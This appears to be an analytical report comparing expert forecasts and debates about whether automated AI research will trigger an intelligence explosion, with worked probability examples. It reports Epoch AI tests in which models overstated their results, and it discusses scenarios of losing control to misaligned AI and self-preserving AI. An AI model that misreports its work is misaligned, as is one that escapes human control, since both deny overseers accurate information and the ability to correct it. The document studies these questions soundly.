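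Experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, while superforecasters disagreed among themselves about whether it did. Experts also expected AGI to change energy consumption massively. Superforecasters doubted that it would, citing technical and physical barriers and human intervention.

Forecasters can give a very low answer either because they doubt that the acceleration would bring AGI or because they doubt that AGI would cause a disaster. If the question assumes only the acceleration, organisers cannot tell which doubt explains the answer, but they could ask about each step separately. Between May 2022 and October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute experimented with linked questions of this sort, known as conditional trees.

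World energy consumption was an awkward measure. It usually grows by a few per cent a year at most, and AI could transform science and office work without coming close to doubling it in one year. A superforecaster who gave a very low answer may have doubted such fast growth in energy use rather than AI's importance.

LEAP's results support this interpretation. In Wave 8, the Forecasting Research Institute found that experts on average gave an 11% chance that AI's impact by 2040 would reach level 10 of its scale, comparable to the rise of humans, while superforecasters gave 8.5%. For level 9, the figures were 24% and 23%. The gap between the two groups was much smaller than in the pilot, although most of the participants were different and the question was broader, covering benefits as well as harm.

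### How far to trust the medians

With eight experts, the median is halfway between the fourth and fifth answers. If the answers were 2, 5, 10, 15, 25, 40, 60 and 80%, the median would be 20%. If one person moved from 25% to 10%, it would fall to 12.5%. METR warns that some of the figures are fragile because participants differed by several orders of magnitude on several questions. The median can also barely change when individual experts move a long way in opposite directions.

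METR invited people who had either done technical AI research or forecast AI progress. Five of the eight experts had a relevant advanced degree or research experience in machine learning. METR acknowledges that the group did not represent AI experts in general. Researchers who take up AI forecasting may well expect faster progress than their colleagues do.

Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had underestimated it, but by less than superforecasters and the general public had. This is a reason to give the experts' 20% more weight than the superforecasters' 8%, but a much weaker reason to accept the experts' forecasts of disaster. In a survey examined in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted the year's progress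 about as well as people who expected it later, so accuracy over one year did not show whose longer-term view was right.

Measuring the outcome would be difficult too. Researchers used to compare models by how well they predicted text, but that misses improvements from post-training, such as better reasoning. The pilot's organisers therefore imagined a panel of experts judging the models' relative economic value. The panel would have to estimate how much computing power the older methods would have needed to match the newer model, a question with no sensible answer if those methods could never have matched it. The target also depends on how fast effective compute grew between 2018 and 2024. It is a millionfold gain if growth was tenfold a year, but only a 15,625-fold gain if growth was fivefold. METR saw signs that some participants had interpreted the terms differently despite the detailed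 definitions.

People who read about the pilot second-hand may miss these problems. The summary in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) includes the rise to 18% but omits that the experts' forecasts hardly changed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives the result as "8–20%", whose endpoints are the medians of two groups but could be read as one group's uncertainty range.

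### Larger surveys since the pilot

METR wanted to understand the disagreement about societal effects before running a larger survey, but none with the threefold question seems to have followed. LEAP's Wave 4 was about AI research, though the highlights that the Forecasting Research Institute published contain no forecast of effective compute. In those highlights, experts tended to predict more progress than superforecasters where the two groups differed, as in the pilot.

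By Wave 8, in spring 2026, that pattern had reversed on some questions. The median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, and the median expert expected this by 2030. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the superforecasters' median date for it was 2047 and the experts' was 2050. If the pilot's organisers repeated it now, the superforecasters might well start above 8%, and asking them to assume that AI succeeds at month-long projects might change their forecasts less.

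LEAP has also returned to the consequences. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes a wave on possible benefits, including a ten-year jump in life expectancy. The previous wave covered global catastrophes, authoritarianism and cybercrime.

AI forecasters could make larger studies much cheaper. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, while AI forecasters now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. But Alexander lists conditional forecasts among the open challenges.

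The pilot's deadline is close, since the last two-year period that could count is 2027 and 2028. AI that began to transform research in late 2028 would come too late, so a low forecast may only mean that forecasters don't expect the acceleration that soon. If effective compute grew throughout 2027 at 1.9 times its old pace, the multiple that METR later estimated for Anthropic's progress, it would have to grow at 4.1 times the old pace in 2028 for the answer to be yes.

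## Joint statements and debates between opposing camps

A joint statement contains only claims that all its signatories accept. Readers can see who agreed to each claim, unlike with an anonymous workshop summary, but they rarely learn how confident each signatory is. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) is unusual because its authors expect very different futures. It appeared in Asterisk magazine on 12 November 2025, four months after the CSET workshop.

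### Two essays and a failed search for disagreement

Both camps had set out their views in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who wrote *AI 2027* with others, expect AI to radically transform the world within a decade. They think progress will stay continuous but speed up sharply around the time AI automates AI research. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan compared AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to bring gradual growth, with no radical break in human history.

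The two sides had already argued in public. Kokotajlo debated Narayanan in June 2025 on Bankless' podcast *LIMITLESS*. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the *AI 2027* side disputed six of the other side's theses, including the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly, that AI progress has strict speed limits, and that people can keep AI under control without aligning its goals with theirs. Kapoor and Narayanan devote a section of *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* to why a middle ground with *AI 2027* is hard to find.

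At the workshop, Larsen, Kapoor and Nicholas Carlini could not find a strong disagreement about the next few years. Carlini then brought the group together and wrote the first draft, and the others rewrote it until they were satisfied that it represented their views.

Someone who had written neither essay wrote the first draft, which was sensible because neither side then set the terms. But the layout makes the authors seem to agree more than they do. Each of the 11 headings states an agreement, while the disagreements appear in the text underneath or in footnotes.

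### What the authors accept, and where they part

Several of the agreements depend on the term "strong AGI". Kapoor and colleagues use it for AI that learns, adapts, works unsupervised and coordinates at least as well as the best people, and does virtually everything they do faster and more cheaply. Until such AI exists, both sides think AI will behave like a normal technology. They expect that if it automates one part of AI research, something else will limit progress, so research will speed up but not dramatically. If strong AGI arrives and companies deploy it within a decade, both sides think the world will be anything but normal. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that their view would then have failed.

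That concession is a small one, because it nearly follows from the definition of strong AGI. People can stay useful by moving on to new tasks only while they are better than AI at doing so, and strong AGI would be better than they are. The main dispute is whether a company could build such a system in the laboratory. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt it because they think strong AGI depends on a system's environment as well as its design, so developers would need feedback from the real world, which takes time to collect. *AI 2027* treats today's systems as early signs of strong AGI.

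The other agreements have similar limits.

| Subject | What all the authors accept | What they still dispute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmarks | AI may beat human experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028 | Whether high scores mean that AI can do the job |
| Everyday tasks | At the end of 2029, AI may still be unable to book a flight reliably | Whether developers will fix such failures within about ten years or need much longer |
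| Alignment | Nobody has solved it, so people should treat every system as possibly misaligned | Whether other safeguards could control superhuman AI |
| Critical systems | Today's AI should not control them on its own | Whether people could hand over such control later, after rigorous checks |
| Automated AI research | Rapid gains in secret would be dangerous | Whether automation would produce rapid gains at all |

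Kapoor and Narayanan see a gap between AI's test scores and its performance in real work, and they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years. *AI 2027* describes a smaller gap and treats tests such as RE-Bench as important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research.

Words such as "may" make these agreements easier to reach. Suppose Greta thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will be unable to book flights reliably at the end of 2029, and Hassan thinks the chance is 80%. Both can truthfully say they wouldn't be very surprised by that outcome, which is close to the wording Kapoor and colleagues chose. If each author had given a probability, readers could tell whether they shared a forecast or only agreed not to rule something out.

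Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2030, Larsen's was 2033 and Lifland's was 2035, so even they thought it would probably not arrive before 2029. Kapoor and Narayanan gave no date.

The closest thing to a stated crux is in a footnote quoting an earlier post by Kapoor and Narayanan. They wrote that better technical design cannot remove the external obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI, but conceded that they were more likely to be wrong about everything if someone achieved recursive self-improvement. The footnote doesn't define "achieved", and by the looser definition AI companies have already done it.

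One reader asked both sides what specific evidence from the next two or three years would change their minds most. The reader also asked the *AI 2027* authors whether AI that does 60–70% of the tasks in AI research, while people still supply the creative ideas, would start an intelligence explosion or still be normal technology. The two sides had said they were working together on measurements to tell the two futures apart, but their joint statement contains none.

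Opposing camps can notice each other's biases but not one they share, so a prediction they agree on can still be wrong. Writers from both camps expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. Ten months after they published this forecast, OpenAI released its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. They could reply that mathematics isn't science or that, as the European Mathematical Society pointed out, people helped. Still, their forecast looks too cautious, and the LEAP panel erred in the same direction.

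### A warning from people who share a concern

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) was published on 28 September 2026. Its 22 authors include the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and Microsoft's Eric Horvitz. According to *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026), they wrote in a personal capacity. All of them consider an intelligence explosion possible and want governments to prepare for one urgently.

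Chan and colleagues concentrate on an intelligence explosion driven by software alone. Companies can deploy better software almost immediately, whereas new chips require factories that take years to build. Once AI matches expert researchers at about today's running costs, one leading company's computers could support the equivalent of millions of top researchers. These AI researchers would develop better AI, which would expand the workforce again.

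The authors list four kinds of friction that might stop this: diminishing returns, shortages of computing power or data, tasks that resist automation, and processes that take a long time, such as training runs of three months or more. They have the most evidence on diminishing returns. Progress can keep accelerating only if r, the returns to research, exceeds 1, and they cite estimates of between 1.2 and 1.9 in three fields of AI. They calculate that if r stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would become ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half.

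That figure depends heavily on the starting speed. In the simple feedback model that distinguished an explosion from a fizzle, the time needed for progress to become ten times as fast is:

time = first doubling time × 0.9 ÷ (1 − 2^(1/r − 1))

With r at 1.9, this comes to 3.2 times the length of the first doubling, and with r at 1.2, to 8.2 times. Getting there in 18 months would require a first doubling of less than six months if r is 1.9, and of little more than two months if r is 1.2. If the first doubling took a year and r were 1.2, getting there would take more than eight years.

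Chan and colleagues acknowledge that if experiments need proportionally more computing power as the largest training runs grow, the limited data suggest that a software-driven explosion is impossible, though nobody knows whether experiments do need this. The researchers also lack direct evidence on how much slow processes would hold back progress, and they report that the productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the level needed to start an explosion.

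A paper like this can show how strong the case is when its supporters make it carefully. It also shows that senior people at competing companies will endorse it publicly. Their employers might benefit from seeming close to a major advance, but they also ask for mandatory reporting, outside auditors and possible limits on how fast capabilities may grow, which would be odd requests if they only wanted to impress investors.

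The paper cannot show how many researchers agree, because anyone who thought an intelligence explosion very unlikely had little reason to sign. It also doesn't show how closely the 22 signatories agree with one another, because they say only that automation "could" trigger an explosion, the same vague word used in the AI Impacts survey, and give no probability. Every claim in *Common Ground*, by contrast, had to be accepted by someone with a reason to object.

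Only some of the 2026 paper's proposals depend on expecting an intelligence explosion. Kapoor and Narayanan already supported independent audits, more openness from AI companies and more technical expertise in government, so the paper's first priority, better information about automated research, has support from both camps. *Common Ground* contains nothing like the paper's second priority, which includes ways to slow or limit automated research. A sceptic would want more evidence before accepting the drawbacks of such limits.

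News reports did not convey the authors' caution clearly. In *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, Olson (2026) first wrote that AI able to automate its own improvement "will" create an explosion, and only later that the authors consider an explosion far from certain.

### Kokotajlo and Erdil

On 27 November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel released a conversation between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind who used to help run Epoch AI. Patel (2026) says in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that he expected a debate, but the two agreed much more than he had anticipated.

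According to Patel's summary, Erdil and Kokotajlo disagreed mainly about the chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more capable than any human expert before 2029, which Erdil put at around 20% and Kokotajlo at above 50%. In the conversation, Erdil gave 10–20% over the next three years, so the summary uses the top of his range and a slightly shorter period.

Erdil traced the difference to the "software-only singularity", a scenario in which AI keeps finding better ways to use companies' fixed stock of computing power and a roughly fixed amount of real data. To cause an explosion, that loop has to produce many tenfold gains before it stops, perhaps fitting ten years of progress into six months. Erdil thought there was too little evidence to give this a high probability. Chan and colleagues acknowledge much the same uncertainty about computing power but draw a more urgent conclusion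 from it.

Kokotajlo's forecast had two steps. AI would fully automate AI research in 2027, which Kokotajlo called slightly more likely than not, and progress would then probably accelerate a lot. Weaknesses such as AI's need for large amounts of data to learn something would disappear fairly quickly after that. A forecast above 50% by the end of 2028 requires a high probability for each step. If Kokotajlo gave full automation a 75% chance by then, the chance of an explosion following in time would have to be more than two-thirds. Erdil could accept the same 75% and still reach 20% overall by giving the second step about 27%. Patel's summary doesn't include whether they also disagreed about the first step, which asking both of them for the two probabilities would have settled.

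They agreed that the gap between their forecasts was not huge and that either probability is high enough to warrant a plan. They also agreed that the United States should stop antagonising China if a safe transition to superintelligence may need a global treaty. They are right that the gap is not huge when the question is whether to plan. A government that learned of a 20% chance of such an upheaval within a few years would have ample reason to prepare, and a 50% chance would change how much it should spend more than whether it should act.

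The gap between their beliefs is large, though. To move from 20% to 50%, someone would need evidence that is four times as likely if an intelligence explosion is coming than if it isn't. Starting from 10%, the evidence would have to be nine times as likely. Their expected dates differ even more. Kokotajlo expected superintelligence the next year, while Erdil's median for full automation was 2040.

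Another crux was how well future AI would treat people once it was far more numerous and capable than they are, and whether the fairly good behaviour of today's systems tells us much about that. Patel introduced Kokotajlo as someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone within a few years. Kokotajlo corrected this, saying that without a substantial slowdown, people would probably lose control to misaligned AI, which is not the same as everyone dying. A survey with one question about catastrophe could easily have missed this distinction.

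People worried about AI also disagree with each other. In Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, gave a one-in-three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slowed down. Erdil named Christiano as another person with more faith in the software-only loop.

### Three pieces of evidence on acceleration

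By late 2026, the two camps had measurements to argue about as well as projections. METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before was the best evidence so far of a feedback loop. Lorica reports that METR's team examined data on performance, computing power and staffing, interviewed roughly 15 employees, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the result. If AI caused 80% of the speed-up, its help alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier rate. METR also found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the following year.

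The finding applies to well-defined tasks at one company. When METR included models from other companies, the estimate fell to 1.4, which suggests that Anthropic had sped up more than its rivals. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) omits the qualification about tasks from its opening summary and reports that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers go faster.

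In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), Google DeepMind reported in October that AI wrote most of its production code, but that its internal measure of capability had kept rising at a steady rate. People still had to guide or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Google DeepMind attributed one unusually strong model to extra computing power and organisational investment.

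Both reports could be right. AI wrote most of the code at both Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but only METR's report found a clear acceleration, so the share of code written by AI is a poor measure of the pace of research. Google DeepMind might have been at an earlier stage, or its measure might have missed gains that METR's index detected. Google DeepMind was also describing its own progress, whereas METR was an outside evaluator, though it depended on Anthropic for data.

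The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) that Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google DeepMind's chief, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains in late November. Perhaps the situation had changed in a month, or perhaps Kavukcuoglu meant only that AI helps build its successors, which can be true even if progress is not accelerating.

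Epoch AI's tests gave reasons for caution. In Owen and Bye's experiment on inventing a training method, the weaker of the two models achieved only 2% of the human method's gain, and both models' write-ups overstated their results. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. None met Epoch AI's standard for employees on any task. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

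### One body of evidence, two readings

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (10 November 2026), Kapoor, Narayanan and Rishi Bommasani call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they describe a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, and they think people and organisations will determine how quickly it has effects. METR's and Epoch AI's results fit this reading, since METR measured mostly tasks with checkable answers and Epoch AI's own work includes many open-ended ones.

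Three days later, Patel gave a shorter timeline in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). Earlier in the year, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away, but now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was the speed of AI's progress in mathematics.

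Patel treats mathematics as a preview of AI research, while Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan could call it the clearest case of a subject with checkable answers. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether AI research has checkable answers too. Chan and colleagues argue that it has many clear measures of success, because an AI agent can change some code, run a test and see whether the model improved. Kokotajlo and Erdil ended their conversation on the same question.

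Epoch AI's experiment suggests that AI models can struggle with research even when results are easy to check. A score shows whether a training method is better, yet the models found only a small part of the gain. One difference from mathematics is that a proof checker can reject thousands of failed attempts with little computing power, whereas testing each training method takes much more. If that is the main obstacle, AI should master AI research later than it did mathematics, and companies with the most computing power should reach that point first. But the evidence is a single test of two models, and newer ones may do much better.

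### Who moved

The table compares what people said at different times. The events they forecast are not identical, so small differences mean little.

| Person | Earlier view | Later view |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kokotajlo | April 2025: strong AGI around 2028. November 2025: around 2030 | November 2026: full automation of AI research slightly more likely than not in 2027 |
| Lifland | April 2025: strong AGI around 2031 | November 2025: around 2035 |
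| Larsen | April 2025: strong AGI around 2031 | November 2025: around 2033 |
| Erdil | 2025: AGI about three decades away | November 2026: full automation around 2040 |
| Patel | Early 2026: superintelligence at least most of a decade away | November 2026: AI equal to the best experts in every field by 2030 |
| Kapoor and Narayanan | By November 2025: self-improvement will not lead to superintelligence | November 2026: automated AI research is a serious prospect but need not end in superintelligence |

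*AI 2027* pushed its forecast dates later during 2025, citing events and improvements to its forecasting model. This counts in the forecasters' favour, because people who always explain away slow progress would have kept their original dates. Kokotajlo has since moved his forecast earlier again.

Erdil, who is known for long timelines, seems to have shortened his a lot. The "three decades" figure may be rounded, since it comes from a chapter heading in an interview that Patel recorded as Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu were launching a company. But even if it was several years too high, a median of 2040 is much earlier.

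Kapoor and Narayanan changed their views the least. They had previously discussed self-improvement very little. By November 2026, they were taking the automation of AI research seriously, but they still held their main conclusion about the pace of change.

Hinton wrote in an October post that the idea of an intelligence explosion is old, but that many leading researchers have only recently come to believe it could happen soon (quoted in Dong 2026, a Chinese-language article about the September paper). This is one person's impression, and Hinton mostly hears from people who already take the risk seriously.

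Kokotajlo and Erdil both shortened their forecasts, but the gap between them did not narrow in relative terms. On an Epoch AI podcast, Erdil recalled a November 2023 discussion with Kokotajlo and Ajeya Cotra. Erdil expected to wait about three times as long for advanced AI as Cotra did, and Cotra about three times as long as Kokotajlo, so Erdil's expected wait was about nine times Kokotajlo's. By November 2026, Erdil expected to wait about 13 years for full automation and Kokotajlo about one year for superintelligence, so the ratio was still around ten.

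Their predictions for 2027 should help show who is right. Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Kokotajlo probably expects that too, so success at either would do little to distinguish their views. Full automation of AI research is a better test. Suppose Kokotajlo gives it a 55% chance in 2027 and Erdil 10%. If it happens, the odds should shift towards Kokotajlo's view by a factor of 5.5. If it doesn't, they should shift towards Erdil's by a factor of two, and Kokotajlo could reasonably ask to wait another year before judging.

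## Kinds of disagreement and how the studies tell them apart

Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about whether AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2027, and by then they will know. Other disagreements about self-improving AI could persist whatever happens, because the people involved use a word differently, believe different theories or want different things. More data would do little to resolve these, so it is worth identifying the kind of disagreement before paying for a study.

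### Why honest experts disagree

On one traditional view, real experts should agree, so disagreement means that somebody is incompetent, self-interested or ideological. In 1996, Jeryl Mumpower and Thomas Stewart argued that these explanations are inadequate, because competent, honest experts with nothing to gain would still disagree. An expert's judgement usually combines several cues, and experts give the cues different weights:

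judgement = weight of cue 1 × score on cue 1 + weight of cue 2 × score on cue 2

Suppose two experts both score today's AI at 8 out of 10 for engineering and 2 out of 10 for choosing research problems. One gives engineering 80% of the weight and rates AI's progress toward automating research at 6.8 out of 10. The other gives choosing problems 80% and gets 3.2. They agree on every fact, and asking for their weights would quickly show why their answers differ.

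This kind of analysis works only if the experts define the problem in the same way, have the same information and organise it by the same principles. Mumpower and Stewart thought that little was known about how to diagnose disagreements when those conditions aren't met. They often aren't met in the debate about AI, where company researchers, for example, see models that academics don't.

Sharing information may do less to resolve disagreement than one would hope. In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, Morgan (2014) describes bringing a junior colleague who has just reviewed the literature to interviews with experts. The colleague points out when an expert's answer conflicts with some group's results. Sometimes the expert has forgotten the results, but more often knows them and discounts them, for example because of doubts about how the group calibrates its instruments.

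### Disputes about words

The philosopher David Chalmers begins *Verbal Disputes* (2011) with an example from William James. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them. Everyone agrees about where the man and the squirrel are, but whether he goes round the squirrel depends on what "go round" means. He does if it means being north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, behind it and on its other side.

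Chalmers calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly because people disagree about what a term means, and partly verbal when they also disagree about something else. To test which kind it is, the people involved stop using the term and look for a sentence from the original dispute, stated without it, that they still disagree about. If there isn't one, the dispute was wholly verbal, except in rare cases where the term is so basic that no other words can express it. They can also give each definition its own label, such as "explosion 1" and "explosion 2", and see whether they still disagree about either.

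Even experts can mean very different things by the same ordinary word. Morgan reports that when members of a scientific committee advising the US Environmental Protection Agency attached probabilities to words, their minimum probabilities for "likely" differed by four orders of magnitude. Some members' range for "likely" overlapped with other members' range for "not likely".

People can also seem to agree when they mean different things. CSET's participants broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion is possible, but some may have meant several years of very fast progress and others a few weeks.

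Cohnitz (2020), in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, writes that if a philosophical dispute is merely verbal, the right response is to declare it over. But *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited* warns that this diagnosis carries a heavy burden of proof, since it implies that careful people have been arguing about nothing. The warning also applies to disputes about AI, because RAND's review found substantial disagreement even among people who share definitions. The choice of words can also have practical consequences, as in Chalmers's examples of laws and contracts. The same is true of a company's safety policy. Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold for automated research depends partly on the wording, and its precautions depend on the answer.

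### Six kinds of disagreement

The studies of AI have found at least six kinds of disagreement. The finding about values comes from *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), a survey of 111 people with experience in machine learning or AI safety.

| Disagreement over | Method that found it | Finding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The meaning of a word | Panel with written reasons | LEAP's high forecasters counted any meaningful help from AI as "substantially assist", while low forecasters used a stricter standard |
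| A near-term fact | Adversarial collaboration | The concerned group gave compulsory testing of AI by 2030 an 80% chance and the sceptics gave it 10%, though both thought it would not affect the risk |
| A causal model | Workshop | CSET's participants talked past each other because they had different pictures of how automation speeds up research |
| Whether one event implies another | Conditional forecasts | METR's experts thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not if AI could replace researchers, but some superforecasters were much more sceptical |
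| The burden of proof | Adversarial collaboration | Both groups wanted extraordinary evidence for extraordinary claims but disagreed about which claim was extraordinary |
| Values | Survey | Field's respondents disagreed, even within the same profession, about when people should build AGI |

Interviews are good for revealing causal models but poor for detecting verbal disputes, because the interviewees never meet. The averages in the MIT-led Delphi study can't distinguish between any of the six kinds of disagreement. Words such as "may" in joint statements can hide disagreements about near-term facts.

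The evidence about values is the weakest. Field asked when we should build AGI, with options from "never" to "as fast as possible". Respondents who said "never" averaged 1.8 out of 5 for agreement that we can always just turn off AI that behaves badly, while those who wanted AGI soon averaged 3.4. The two groups might care about the same things and disagree only about the danger. A better test would be to ask everyone whether they would go ahead with building AGI if the chance of catastrophe were, say, 5%.

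### Diagnosing one dispute

Ines says automated AI research will cause an explosion, and Jonas says it won't. They first replace "explosion" with a claim they could check: by the end of 2032, some company's AI will improve for a full year at ten times its 2025 pace or faster. They also agree that "automated" means AI does all the research without people.

If Ines and Jonas now both give the new sentence a 54% chance, they disagreed only about what the words meant. Jonas may have taken "explosion" to mean that AI would advance beyond human understanding within weeks. If Ines instead gives the new sentence 54% and Jonas gives it 9%, having given an "explosion" only 1%, then their dispute was partly about wording, but most of it remains.

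Next, they estimate the chance that a company will automate its research by the end of 2030, and the chance of the tenfold pace if it does. In this simplified example, both think the tenfold pace is impossible without that automation. Jonas could have reached 9% in several ways.

| | Automation by 2030 | Tenfold pace if automated | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ines | 90% | 60% | 54% |
| Jonas, if they disagree about automation | 15% | 60% | 9% |
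| Jonas, if they disagree about its effect | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Jonas, if they disagree about both | 45% | 20% | 9% |

If Jonas gives automation 15%, they disagree about a near-term fact, and tests of AI's research ability should help. If Jonas gives it 90%, such tests are nearly useless, because they disagree about what automation implies. In a mixed case, the ratios show how much each part contributes:

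ratio of overall forecasts = ratio for automation × ratio for the effect

In the last row, Ines's overall forecast is six times Jonas's, because Ines gives automation twice the chance and a tenfold pace given automation three times the chance. They therefore disagree more about the effect of automation than about whether it will happen.

Suppose Ines and Jonas disagree only about the effect, at 60% and 10%. Each says what observation within two years would change their mind. Ines might want to know whether AI gets more progress from the same number of chips, while Jonas might wait for AI to come up with a new idea as important as deep learning. If each considers the other's test irrelevant, they have different causal models.

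If they choose the same observation, they should also say how much more likely it would be if automation leads to the tenfold pace than if it doesn't. Suppose both say four times as likely. After seeing it, Ines should move from 60% to 86%, and Jonas from 10% to 31%. They interpret the evidence in the same way but start from different probabilities, so their disagreement is about the burden of proof. A second, independent finding of the same strength would move Jonas to 64%. If Jonas instead thinks the observation is equally likely either way, their disagreement is again about causal models.

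None of this tests their values. To test those, they could both assume a 30% chance of the tenfold pace, agree on what would follow from it, and say whether they would allow the research to go ahead. Researchers also need to compare what people say would change their minds with what those people later do, because participants in the adversarial collaboration sometimes misjudged what would affect them.

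### Published ways of sorting experts

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) classify people rather than disagreements. They distinguish transformationalists, who expect AI to change society profoundly, from sceptics, who doubt that it will. Strong transformationalists think the change is inevitable, and weak ones think it likely. Weak sceptics also make long-range predictions but use different models, while strong sceptics think such predictions are meaningless or not worth prioritising.

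Surveys are bad at capturing the views of strong sceptics. Someone who thinks nobody can predict technology decades ahead may reject the question of how likely an intelligence explosion is, which is different from thinking it unlikely. Morgan makes the related point that people can know a lot about a subject without being able to predict it, especially where the outcome depends on how individuals and societies behave.

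Fisher and Severini trace the split to three questions: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can predict technology, and whether its growth is exponential. Ray Kurzweil, a futurist, and Theodore Modis, who studies growth patterns, have argued about the last of these for years. Kurzweil expects each technology to level off but its successors to keep overall progress exponential. Modis expects overall progress to follow an S-curve as well. On the standard S-curve, the growth rate falls as the ceiling approaches:

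growth rate = initial rate × (1 − current level ÷ ceiling)

An S-curve at 1% of its ceiling grows only 1% slower than an exponential curve, and at 10% it grows 10% slower. Early data therefore can't show where the ceiling is, or whether there is one. Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72%, though he called this notional. Internet use in the United States has since passed 90%.

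Fisher and Severini conclude that debates about whether AI will transform society are mainly philosophical, not technical. That is reasonable for Kurzweil's claims about the history of the universe but too strong for automated AI research, where people also disagree about measurable things, such as whether experiments need more computing power as models grow. Fisher and Severini make a better point about expert surveys. Nick Bostrom based the timelines in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* on surveys in which, they say, about 68% of respondents came from conferences run by the surveys' creators. If people who already accept a theory are more likely to attend and reply, their answers can be mistaken for independent evidence for it.

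*The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2026) sorts views by the outcome they predict. Under the dominance doctrine, whoever builds superintelligence first can overpower everyone else. Under the extinction doctrine, people lose control of superintelligence and probably die out. Under the replacement doctrine, AI takes over much human work but leaves states and economies recognisable.

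This scheme shows why we can't tell much about someone's view just from whether they expect an intelligence explosion. People who hold the dominance doctrine and people who hold the extinction doctrine mostly agree that AI will automate AI research and then improve very fast. They disagree about whether its operators can keep control of it, so data on the pace of research would not settle their dispute.

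The doctrines describe people less well. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, appears under all three. Amadori and colleagues cite his essay on export controls under dominance, his 10–25% estimate of catastrophe under extinction, and another of his essays as an example of replacement. They acknowledge that many experts hedge between doctrines. They work at ControlAI and Conjecture, and ControlAI campaigns against building superintelligence, so someone with other priorities might have drawn the boundaries differently.

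### Clusters or a continuum

Field found that certain beliefs tended to occur together and inferred two worldviews from the pattern. People with the "controllable tool" view tend to think that AI will have no goals of its own, that we can always turn it off, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. Those with the "uncontrollable agent" view expect AI to develop a drive for self-preservation and think researchers should worry about catastrophe. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) later described these as "two polarized camps".

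Correlation doesn't imply polarisation. Height and weight are correlated, but people don't fall into two distinct size groups. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that those risks are generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least 20% must have agreed with both, although the statements belong to opposite worldviews. The two beliefs are compatible, and someone between those worldviews might well hold both.

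The spread of answers doesn't settle the matter either. On whether future AI will be a tool without its own goals, the mean was 3.06 out of 5 and the standard deviation 1.07. Suppose half of a panel answers 2 and half answers 4. The standard deviation is 1.0. Now suppose 40% answer 3, with 20% each at 2 and 4 and 10% each at 1 and 5. It is 1.1, almost the same, though only the split panel has two camps. A measure called the bimodality coefficient separates them:

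bimodality = (skewness² + 1) ÷ kurtosis

Skewness measures how lopsided the answers are, and kurtosis measures how much of their spread comes from extreme answers. The coefficient is 1 for the split panel and 0.4 for the other panel, compared with about 0.33 for a bell curve and about 0.56 for a perfectly even spread. Anyone with Field's individual answers could calculate the coefficient for them. The published share who agreed, 37%, is between the split panel's 50% and the other panel's 30%, and closer to 30%.

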